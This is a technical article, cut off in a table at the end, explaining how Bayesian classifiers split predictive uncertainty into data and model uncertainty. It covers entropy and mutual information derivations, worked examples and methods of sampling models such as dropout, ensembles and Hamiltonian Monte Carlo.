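# Predictive and model uncertainty in Bayesian classifiers, and whether either one signals errors

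## One classifier's confidence and the spread of many classifiers

In machine learning, a Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of many plausible models. Researchers attach two scores to its output. Predictive uncertainty measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread across the possible classes. Model uncertainty is the part of predictive uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the models. Both scores are meant to help people decide which outputs to trust. A hospital, for example, might send the most uncertain scans to a doctor and accept the classifier's output for the rest.

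### Class probabilities from a single network

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one number per class. In a neural network, the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For a handwritten digit, a network might return 0.90 for "4", 0.08 for "9" and a total of 0.02 for the other eight digits. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) interpret such numbers as degrees of belief in each outcome. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these numbers, called the maximum probability.

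A classifier can assign a high maximum probability to a wrong answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with probability 83.14% and the other as "stone wall" with probability 87.63%. Two such mistakes prove little by themselves, since a classifier that is right on 85% of the predictions it makes with 85% probability is still wrong on the other 15%.

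A more basic limitation is that the softmax output depends on a single setting of the parameters. Training starts from random weights, runs through the data in random order and stops at one of many settings that would fit the data about equally well. The softmax output can reflect noise in the labels. For example, if half the training images of a certain shape are labelled "4" and half are labelled "9", a well-fitted network gives each label a probability of about 0.5. But the output contains no information about how much the answer would have changed had training stopped at a different setting. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, warn that normalised scores do not necessarily capture uncertainty about the model.

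### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Many straight lines can separate black dots on the left of a sheet of paper from white dots on the right when there is a gap between the two groups. Close to the dots, these lines give nearly the same classification. Further up the sheet they fan out, and a new point there falls on the black side of some lines and the white side of others, so the training data do not determine its class.

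The spread of the classifiers that fit the data depends on which kinds of boundary are allowed. In *Reliable Classification*, Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014) illustrate a case in which every straight line that fits the training points puts the query point in the white class. When curved boundaries are also allowed, some that fit put the same point in the black class. The spread narrows with more data and widens with a more flexible family of models.

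Bayesian inference gives each candidate a weight. Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $D$ for the training data. A prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what one assumes about the parameters beforehand, and the likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ measures how well a given setting explains the data. Together they yield the posterior, the probability distribution over the parameters after training:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

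A posterior with a sharp peak means that the data have nearly fixed the parameters, and a broad one means that many different settings remain plausible. To classify an input $x$, one averages the class probabilities of all settings, each weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,\theta_t)$$

The left side is the averaged prediction, called the posterior predictive distribution. The right side is what people compute in practice. They draw $T$ parameter settings (the sampled models), run the input through each, and average the resulting probabilities. For a neural network, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because $p(D)$ requires an integral over every combination of weights. The sampled models therefore come from approximations, such as repeated passes with dropout (randomly switching off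 units) or an ensemble of separately trained networks.

Averaging predictions also discards information about how much is unknown. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two observers of a coin. One is certain that the coin is fair, while the other knows nothing about its bias and considers every bias equally probable. Both arrive at an averaged prediction of one half for heads, although only the second has anything left to learn about the coin's bias. Senge and colleagues use the same example and say that the ignorance has been "averaged out". Recovering it requires keeping the individual predictions as well as their mean.

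### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy turns a set of class probabilities into a single number. For $C$ classes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a 0.5/0.5 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.693, and a 0.99/0.01 split has an entropy of 0.056. Entropy does not depend on which class is most probable. Bhatt and colleagues note that this is useful when a system only has to decide whether to call in a human expert.

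Two hypothetical cases show why the entropy of the averaged prediction is not enough on its own. In the first, a set of sampled models classifies a smeared handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Every model assigns probability 0.5 to each, so the average does too, and its entropy is 0.693 nats. The models' predictions are identical, and the uncertainty comes from the smear, which has destroyed the information needed to tell the two digits apart. Thousands more training images would not recover that information, though a better scan of the same page might.

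If the input is a crisp capital letter instead of a smear, it belongs to a class that the training data did not contain. Half the sampled models might give 0.99 to "4" and the other half 0.99 to "9". The average is again 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, but each model's own entropy is only 0.056. Almost all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. More data might remove this kind of uncertainty, in this case labelled letters and a class to put them in.

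The letter is an idealised case, because sampled models may not disagree about a strange input. If all of them gave 0.99 to "4", the entropy of the average would also be 0.056, and neither score would indicate a problem.

### Names for the quantities

The data uncertainty is the entropy of each sampled model's prediction, averaged over the models. It is 0.693 for the smear and 0.056 for the letter. Subtracting it from the predictive uncertainty gives the model uncertainty, which is zero for the smear and 0.637 for the letter. The model uncertainty equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters.

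| Quantity | How to compute it | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Total uncertainty, predictive entropy |
| Data uncertainty | Mean of the sampled models' entropies | Aleatoric uncertainty, expected entropy |
| Model uncertainty | Predictive uncertainty minus data uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, BALD score |

Predictive uncertainty is the sum of model uncertainty and data uncertainty, so model uncertainty can never exceed it. An input with high model uncertainty therefore also has high predictive uncertainty, but an input can have high predictive uncertainty and low model uncertainty, as with the smear.

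Other authors use the same words differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" for doubt about which family of models to fit, and "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about the parameters within that family. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) prefer "estimation uncertainty" for the parameters, because statisticians already use "approximation error" for the gap between the best model in the family and the best model overall. Kendall and Gal, like Bhatt and colleagues, apply "model uncertainty" to the parameters. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, "epistemic" in machine learning also usually refers to the parameters after training.

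A score computed from the posterior assumes that the chosen model family contains a good enough model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think this assumption is safe for deep networks, which can represent almost any relationship. Gruber and colleagues object that the argument only works if the inputs include every relevant feature, measured without error, and in many applications they do not. Their objection seems right, so low model uncertainty means only that the sampled models agree, and they may share a mistaken assumption.

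Readers need to check formulas as well as names. Kendall and Gal introduce the entropy of the averaged prediction when discussing epistemic uncertainty, but that entropy also includes label noise. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty using densities, information and variances, which are different quantities. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions directly contradict each other.

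### From risk analysis to machine learning

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are much older than neural networks. As Gruber and colleagues recount, historians use them for two views of probability that developed between the times of Pascal and Laplace. The aleatoric view treats a probability as the stable frequency of an event, and the epistemic view treats it as a degree of belief.

Risk analysts later applied the words to uncertainty in models. One of the larger exercises was the 1996 performance assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in the United States. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000) describes how the assessment separated uncertainty about which disruptions might strike the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years from uncertainty about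 the values of many inputs to the calculation. Better measurement could narrow the range of the inputs, but no amount of study could settle which disruptions will happen.

The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty was already in doubt. Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, held that the classification depends on the goals of the analysis. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard asked whether the classification was unique and clear. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, drew a pragmatic distinction in which uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

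On that definition, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the modelling set-up. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a thrown die. If we know only that it was thrown, the uncertainty about the result is entirely aleatoric. If we could measure its starting position and every rotation, we could predict the result, and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. Similarly, two classes may overlap on one measured feature but separate once a second feature is available. Data uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs, which is why a better scan can help with the smeared digit.

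Senge and colleagues brought the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty into classification, using a data set of patients with chest pain. Their motive was that a doctor who is unsure for lack of knowledge can consult the literature or ask a colleague before deciding. They avoided averaging because it hides this lack of knowledge. In their method, a class is plausible to the extent that some model with good support in the data gives it a high probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. These differ from the entropy-based quantities with the same names in the table.

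Kendall and Gal applied the distinction to deep learning for computer vision. They trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene and mapped both kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one scene where the network failed to mark the footpath, epistemic uncertainty rose and aleatoric uncertainty did not. This is encouraging, but a single failure cannot establish how often the pattern holds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, published in 2021, then made the distinction widely known in machine learning, according to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026).

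Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the entropy formula to Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments and to later research on choosing which data to label next, where the aim was to find observations that would be informative about a model's parameters. Gal and co-workers first explicitly attached the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to its terms in 2017. The formula was therefore not derived from the risk analysts' definitions, and a separate argument is needed to show that it measures what they had in mind.

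### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

People who deploy classifiers mostly want an uncertainty score for two purposes. The first is to catch errors. Misclassified inputs should score higher than correctly classified ones, so that the classifier can abstain on the inputs with the highest scores. The second is to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, like the letter among the digits. Researchers commonly evaluate scores for both purposes with AUROC, the probability that a random input of the kind they want to catch scores higher than a random input of the other kind.

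Detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are overlapping but different tasks. A classifier is likely to mislabel a smeared digit even if the digit belongs to the training distribution, while a photograph from an unfamiliar camera may be OOD and still get the correct label. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible score for abstaining on errors differs from the best one for detecting OOD inputs, so a score's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

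The invented examples suggest using predictive uncertainty to detect errors and model uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. Kendall and Gal make a similar claim about OOD inputs, that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs from outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. Bickford Smith and colleagues list Kendall and Gal's account of how the two behave away from the training data as one of the misleading implications of the standard view. The practical questions are therefore how well each score ranks a classifier's errors and how well it picks out inputs unlike the training data.

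## Splitting predictive uncertainty into data and model uncertainty

Model uncertainty is a difference between two entropies. A short derivation shows why this difference measures disagreement among the sampled models. Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability that sampled model $t$ gives to class $c$, and let $\bar p_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,c}$ be the averaged prediction.

### Deriving the identity

Predictive uncertainty is the entropy of $\bar p$. Substituting the definition of $\bar p_c$ for its first appearance, and moving the average over models to the front, gives

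$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log\bar p_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\Big(-\sum_c p_{t,c}\log\bar p_c\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is a cross-entropy. If the surprise of a label is minus the logarithm of the probability one gave it, the cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who expects labels to follow $\bar p$ when they really follow $p_t$. It splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_c p_{t,c}\log\bar p_c=\underbrace{-\sum_c p_{t,c}\log p_{t,c}}_{H(p_t)}+\underbrace{\sum_c p_{t,c}\log\frac{p_{t,c}}{\bar p_c}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\bar p)}$$

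The first part is the surprise that remains even for someone who knows $p_t$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise from using $\bar p$ in place of $p_t$. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over the models gives the full identity:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{model}}$$

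Model uncertainty is the average divergence of the sampled models' predictions from their mean. It is zero only if every model gives the same probabilities. It reaches its maximum, $\log C$ for $C$ classes, when each model puts all its probability on one class and the models are split evenly among the classes.

The same quantity is a mutual information. Suppose one draws a model from the posterior and then draws a label from that model's prediction. The mutual information between label and parameters compares their joint distribution with what it would be if they were independent:

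$$I(y;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y,\theta)}{p(y)\,p(\theta)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)}\right]$$

Every term here is conditional on the input and the training data. The joint probability is $p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)$, so $p(\theta)$ cancels and leaves the average KL divergence. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) give this proof in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, but they would rather compare the models with each other than with an average that may not match any plausible model.

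### Four cases worked by hand

The arithmetic is short with two classes. All values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which give values in bits, and 0.693 nats equals 1 bit.

| Sampled models' predictions | Predictive | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99/0.01, half 0.01/0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All 0.99/0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
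| Half 0.9/0.1, half 0.6/0.4 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |

The first two rows show the smeared digit and the capital letter from earlier. For the letter, the KL divergence gives the model uncertainty directly. Each model's prediction diverges from the even average by $0.99\log(0.99/0.5)+0.01\log(0.01/0.5)=0.676-0.039=0.637$.

In the third row, the earlier case in which all the models mistake the letter for a "4", both scores are low. Both can also be low for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. The usual attacks raise the probability of one class, which lowers predictive uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that a successful attack of this kind also forces model uncertainty down, because model uncertainty cannot be larger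 than predictive uncertainty.

The fourth row is probably closer to ordinary practice. All the models favour the first class, but with different confidence. Their average prediction is 0.75/0.25, with an entropy of 0.562. The two groups have entropies of 0.325 and 0.673, which average 0.499. Their divergences from the mean prediction are 0.072 and 0.054, which average 0.063. Model uncertainty is therefore only about 11% of the total, even though the groups differ by 30 percentage points in the probability of the first class.

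*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) uses these finite averages to estimate mutual information for networks with dropout. As the number of passes grows, the estimate approaches the mutual information under the approximate posterior, which may differ from the value under the true one. With few models, the estimate is also too low on average. If only two models are drawn in the second case, there is a 50% chance that both come from the same group, which makes the estimate zero. The expected estimate is therefore 0.319, half the correct value. The estimate of data uncertainty does not have this bias, because it is a plain average.

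### What the true label would reveal

Mutual information is symmetric, so model uncertainty is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters from learning the input's true label.

The second case shows this without any neural network. Suppose the two groups of models are equally plausible, so the uncertainty about which group is right is $\log 2=0.693$ nats. If the true label is the first class, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first group to 0.99, which leaves an entropy of 0.056. If it is the second class, the second group's weight rises to 0.99 and the entropy is the same. Either way, the label removes 0.637 nats, which is the model uncertainty in the table. In the first case, all models give both labels the same probability, so learning the label doesn't change their weights and the reduction is zero.

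The fourth case needs an average over the two possible labels. The first label has probability 0.75 and would shift the weights of the two groups to 0.6 and 0.4. The second has probability 0.25 and would shift them to 0.2 and 0.8. The expected remaining entropy is 0.630, a reduction of 0.063. This expectation uses the probabilities from the averaged prediction, so it can be wrong if they are wrong. For the capital letter, for example, the models assign probability to only two labels, and neither is correct.

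The second reading comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the inputs that a person should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to choose the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior:

$$H[\theta\mid D]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta\mid y,x,D]\big]$$

Computing this directly is hard. The parameters may have very many dimensions, and the calculation requires a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. Houlsby and colleagues used the symmetry of mutual information to rewrite the objective as

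$$H[y\mid x,D]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]$$

These are entropies over a few class labels, and the same posterior is used for all the candidates, so the method works even for Gaussian process classifiers, which place a distribution over functions and have infinitely many parameters. Houlsby and colleagues named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because the first term can be high and the second low only when individual models are confident about different answers. *BatchBALD* (2019) gives the same explanation for deep networks.

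Choosing inputs by predictive uncertainty alone can instead favor points where another label adds little. Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations in which such a method repeatedly queries points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested this on regression, where the output is a number. They called the data and model parts of the entropy aleatoric and epistemic. They ran 150 rounds of active learning on three small problems, with five repetitions of each.

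On a problem whose noise varied with the input, selecting by model uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for predictive uncertainty (higher is better). On a simulated system with more complicated noise, the values were 1.18 and 0.57. On the third problem they were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, which Depeweg and colleagues attribute to both scores rising in the same region. The split helped where noise and lack of data were in different places, and these toy problems separated the two unusually cleanly.

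Gal and colleagues found a much smaller advantage on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They began with 20 labelled images and added ten per round. To reach a 5% test error, the network needed 335 images with BALD, 355 with predictive uncertainty and 835 with random selection. With only three repetitions, the 20-image gap between BALD and predictive uncertainty is weak evidence that either score is better. The two may have performed similarly because most MNIST digits are easy to read, which leaves little data uncertainty to subtract.

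### Maximum probability and variation ratio

The best performer in that experiment was neither of the two entropy-based scores. The variation ratio, which needed 295 images, is one minus the maximum probability of the averaged prediction:

$$v(x)=1-\max_c \bar p_c$$

The variation ratio depends only on the average of the sampled models' predictions, so it cannot distinguish the smear from the letter. Both have a maximum probability of 0.5 and a variation ratio of 0.5. The ratio is 0.01 in the third case and 0.25 in the fourth. Gal and colleagues therefore group it with predictive entropy as a measure of lack of confidence.

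The variation ratio and predictive uncertainty always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are three or more. An averaged prediction of 0.5/0.5/0 has a variation ratio of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693, while 0.6/0.2/0.2 has a lower variation ratio, 0.4, and a higher entropy, 0.950. The variation ratio is the total probability of all classes except the most likely one, which is also the probability of an error if the averaged probabilities are correct. Entropy also depends on how that probability is divided among those classes.

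The name "variation ratio" can cause confusion because there is also a counting version. To compute it, one draws a label from each model's prediction and takes the share of draws that differ from the most frequent label. With many draws, this share approaches $1-\max_c\bar p_c$. Counting each model's most probable class instead gives a different score. In the fourth case, every model gives the first class the highest probability, so this score is 0, although the variation ratio is 0.25 and the model uncertainty is 0.063.

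### A decomposition by variance

Entropy is not the only quantity that splits in this way. Depeweg and colleagues also derive a version from the law of total variance, by which the variance of an outcome equals the average variance within the models plus the variance between the models' means. For a classifier, take the outcome to be 1 if the label is class $c$ and 0 otherwise. An outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so

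$$\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,c}(1-p_{t,c})+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)^2$$

The first term on the right corresponds to data uncertainty and the second, written $\sigma_c^2$, to model uncertainty. In the fourth case the equation becomes $0.1875=0.165+0.0225$, so model uncertainty makes up 12% of the total, close to the 11% from entropy. For the letter it becomes $0.25=0.0099+0.2401$, so the share is 96%, compared with 92% from entropy.

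Klaß, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift*, use a version that Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2018, which handles all the classes together. It consists of two matrices with one row and one column per class:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_t)-p_tp_t^{\top}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(p_t-\bar p)(p_t-\bar p)^{\top}$$

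The diagonals contain the variances just described. The second matrix's off-diagonal entries are covariances between classes. A negative covariance means that models which give more probability to one class give less to the other. For the letter, the entry for "4" and "9" is −0.2401, which identifies them as the two classes the models disagree about. Mutual information is a single number, so it can't identify those classes.

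The drawback is a larger output. When Klaß and colleagues classified the 26 lowercase letters from the motion of a sensor-equipped pen, each matrix had 676 entries per input. Ranking inputs requires reducing the matrix to a single number, for instance by adding up the diagonal. That sum gives equal variances the same weight in every class, which mutual information does not.

### Approximating mutual information by variances

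The exact relation between the two decompositions comes from a Taylor expansion. Entropy is a sum of terms $h(p)=-p\log p$, one per class, and each term has first derivative $-1-\log p$ and second derivative $-1/p$. Expanding around the mean probability gives

$$h(p_{t,c})\approx h(\bar p_c)+h'(\bar p_c)\,(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)-\frac{(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)^2}{2\bar p_c}$$

Averaging over the models removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean average to zero. Summing over the classes then leaves the data uncertainty on the left, and rearranging gives

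$$I(y;\theta)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)\approx\frac{1}{2}\sum_c\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\bar p_c}$$

In the fourth case the formula gives $\frac{1}{2}(0.0225/0.75+0.0225/0.25)=0.060$, close to the exact 0.063. For the letter it gives 0.480 instead of 0.637, about a quarter too low. The approximation works well only when the models' predictions lie near their mean.

Smith and Gal had already connected variance to mutual information by a different expansion. They replaced $\log p$ with $p-1$ and found that the leading term of mutual information is the sum of the variances, with no factor of one half and no division by the mean. They suggest that this may explain why several researchers could detect adversarial examples from the variance of the softmax outputs, a method that had little theoretical justification.

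The two approximations are equal when every mean probability is 0.5, as for the letter. In the fourth case the plain sum is 0.045, which is further from the exact value than the other approximation, 0.060. The plain sum replaces $\log p$ with $p-1$, which is accurate only for probabilities near 1. At $p=0.01$, $\log p$ is −4.6 but $p-1$ is −0.99, so the plain sum gives too little weight to classes with low probability.

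The argument does not extend to every score that resembles a variance. Gal and colleagues also tested the standard deviation of each class probability, averaged over the classes. It needed 695 images to reach 5% error, about twice as many as BALD. Taking square roots before averaging can change how inputs rank. Suppose one input has standard deviations of 0.49 for two of ten classes and zero for the rest, while another has 0.1 for all ten. The second ranks slightly higher by average standard deviation, at 0.1 against 0.098, but its summed variance is only 0.1, against 0.48 for the first. This may explain part of the poor result, although Gal and colleagues did not test it.

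### Rare classes and a score for each class

Dividing by the mean probability matters most for classes with low mean probability. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 across the models, the class contributes 0.0001 nats to the approximation when its mean is 0.5 and 0.0025 nats, 25 times as much, when its mean is 0.02. The exact contributions are 0.0001 and 0.0026 nats if half the models lie one standard deviation above the mean and half lie one below. The same spread contributes more at the lower mean because a change from 1% to 3% triples the probability, while a change from 49% to 51% raises it by only about 4%.

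Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, turn each term of the sum into a score for its class:

$$u_c(x)=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{2\bar p_c}$$

The motive for measuring uncertainty per class is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A doctor may want to know whether the models disagree about two harmless conditions or about a harmless one and a dangerous one, but the total mutual information may be the same in both cases. Raw variance is a poor guide for rare classes because it cannot exceed $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$. At a mean probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.0099, however strongly the models disagree. The limit for $u_c$ is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\bar p_c)$, which approaches one half as the class becomes rarer.

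Mutual information also has an exact division by class, which Toure and Stephens give as

$$m_c(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,c}\log\frac{p_{t,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

These terms add up exactly to the model uncertainty. Toure and Stephens prefer $u_c$ because $m_c$ shrinks to zero as the mean probability does. But for the same reason, $u_c$ can differ greatly from the quantity it approximates when a class is rare.

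The approximation can be far from the exact value in extreme cases. Suppose one model in a hundred gives a rare class probability 1, and the other 99 give it probability 0. With two classes, the exact contribution of the rare class is 0.046, while $u_c$ is 0.495. Summed over both classes, the true model uncertainty is 0.056 and the approximation is 0.5. The predictive uncertainty is also 0.056, so the approximate model uncertainty is about nine times the total it should be part of. In such cases it is better to treat $u_c$ as a separate score that gives rare classes extra weight.

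Toure and Stephens provide a check for such failures. They compare the next term of the expansion, which depends on how lopsided the models' predictions are, with the term they keep:

$$\rho_c=\frac{|m_{3,c}|}{3\,\bar p_c\,\sigma_c^2},\qquad m_{3,c}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)^3$$

They treat values above 0.3 as a warning and describe that threshold as a tolerance to adjust for each task. In the example where one model's predictions differ from the rest, $\rho_c$ for the rare class is about 33, so the check works. It fails for the capital letter because the two groups lie symmetrically around the mean, which makes $\rho_c$ exactly zero even though the approximation is a quarter too low. A low value therefore rules out only one source of error. Since the exact mutual information is just as easy to compute from the same samples, the approximation is useful mainly for its class scores.

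Toure and Stephens tested the class scores on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, as well as on OOD inputs. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs, sorted them into four grades of severity and counted the top two as critical. A Bayesian network made 30 passes over each test image, and a deferral rule set aside the images with the highest scores. Toure and Stephens measured risk as the share of critical cases among the remaining images that the network had classified as safe, combined over different rates of deferral.

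Scores from the critical classes reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information, and by 56.2% compared with the variance baselines. The comparison favours these scores because they used the list of critical grades, and the risk measure counted only errors on those grades. It supports using such a score when the critical classes are known in advance, but does not establish that the score ranks errors better in general. Toure and Stephens also found that the quality of the posterior approximation affected the results at least as much as the choice of score.

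## How the sampled models are drawn

The decomposition takes the sampled models as given, but the method of drawing them largely decides how much they can disagree. The scoring is the same for every method. For an input $x$, with $T$ sampled models and $C$ classes:

1. Draw $T$ parameter settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$.
2. Run $x$ through each model and store the $T$ vectors of class probabilities.
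3. Average the vectors to get $\bar p$.
4. Compute the entropy of $\bar p$ (predictive uncertainty).
5. Average the entropies of the stored vectors (data uncertainty).
6. Subtract the second value from the first (model uncertainty).

The stored array holds $T\times C$ numbers per input, and it also yields the variation ratio and the variances without any further passes.

Step 3 has to average probabilities. Some ensembles instead average the scores that go into the softmax. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call this geometric pooling in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. With geometric pooling, the subtraction in step 6 no longer gives a mutual information, which can't be negative. For example, if one model gives 0.99/0.01 and another gives 0.5/0.5, geometric pooling yields about 0.91/0.09, with an entropy of 0.306. The models' own entropies average 0.375, so the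 subtraction gives a model uncertainty of −0.069.

### Sampling around one solution

Monte Carlo dropout requires the least change to ordinary training. One trains with dropout and leaves it switched on at test time. In the notation of Smith and Gal, each pass uses the weights

$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

where $M$ is the trained weight matrix and $z$ is a fresh random mask. One training run therefore supplies as many models as one likes, at a cost of one forward pass each. People usually fix the dropout rate by hand, although it is possible to learn it, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on a setting that the data did not determine. A high rate can also hurt accuracy. When Smith and Gal retrained the last layers of an image network to tell cats from dogs, the average of 20 dropout passes was less accurate than the same network with dropout switched off.

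Dropout is a special case of variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ and adjusts $q$ during training. The training objective is to maximise

$$\int q(\theta)\log p(D\mid\theta)\,d\theta-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term rewards settings that explain the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. Maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. The most common choice for $q$ is an independent Gaussian for each weight, which roughly doubles the number of parameters because each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation.

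Smith and Gal note that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, partly because this divergence is asymmetric. Suppose the posterior consists of two equal, well-separated peaks. A $q$ that matches one peak exactly and puts no weight on the other has a divergence of only $\log 2=0.693$. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks would put much of its weight on the poor settings between them, which can make the divergence far larger. The optimisation therefore tends to fit only one peak.

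The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature matrix of the negative log posterior at that point. The variance is small in directions where the fit worsens quickly and large in directions where it barely changes. The curvature matrix is far too large to use for a whole network, so the last-layer version treats all earlier layers as fixed. A last layer with 512 inputs and ten classes has 5,130 parameters, and its matrix has about 26 million entries, which is manageable. At test time, each input passes through the earlier layers once, and only the last layer is drawn $T$ times. However, all the sampled models share the same features, so if those features map a capital letter close to the handwritten fours, most of the models will classify it as a "4".

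SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian, but it uses the weights the optimiser passes through. It continues training for some epochs at a fairly high learning rate and records the weights at intervals. The Gaussian's mean is the average of the recorded weights, and its covariance is calculated from their deviations from that average. SWAG needs somewhat more computation than one training run.

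### Reaching several solutions

A deep ensemble consists of $T$ networks trained separately from different random starting weights, usually with the data in a different order each time. This requires $T$ training runs and storing all $T$ networks, but the members can end up at solutions far apart, with different features as well as different last layers.

Ensemble members are drawn from the possible outcomes of a training procedure, and the distribution of those outcomes may differ from the posterior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) tests this with linear regression, using 60 parameters and 20 training points. Gradient descent leaves the starting weights unchanged in every direction that the training points do not constrain. The variance among 256 ensemble members therefore depended on the scale of the starting weights, and it matched a formula based on that scale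 with a median error of 1.9%. It equalled the true Bayesian variance only when that scale equalled the scale of the prior. Deep classifiers are not linear, but the example shows that disagreement between members can depend on an arbitrary choice.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to sampling the true posterior. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball on it. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to follow its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples match the posterior in the long run. Each step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so HMC serves mainly as a reference for small problems. It can also take an impractically long time to move from one solution to another, so people often run several chains from different starting points.

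| Method | Training cost | Cost per input | Where the samples lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | $T$ passes | Around one solution |
| Variational Gaussian | One run, about twice the parameters | $T$ passes | Around one solution |
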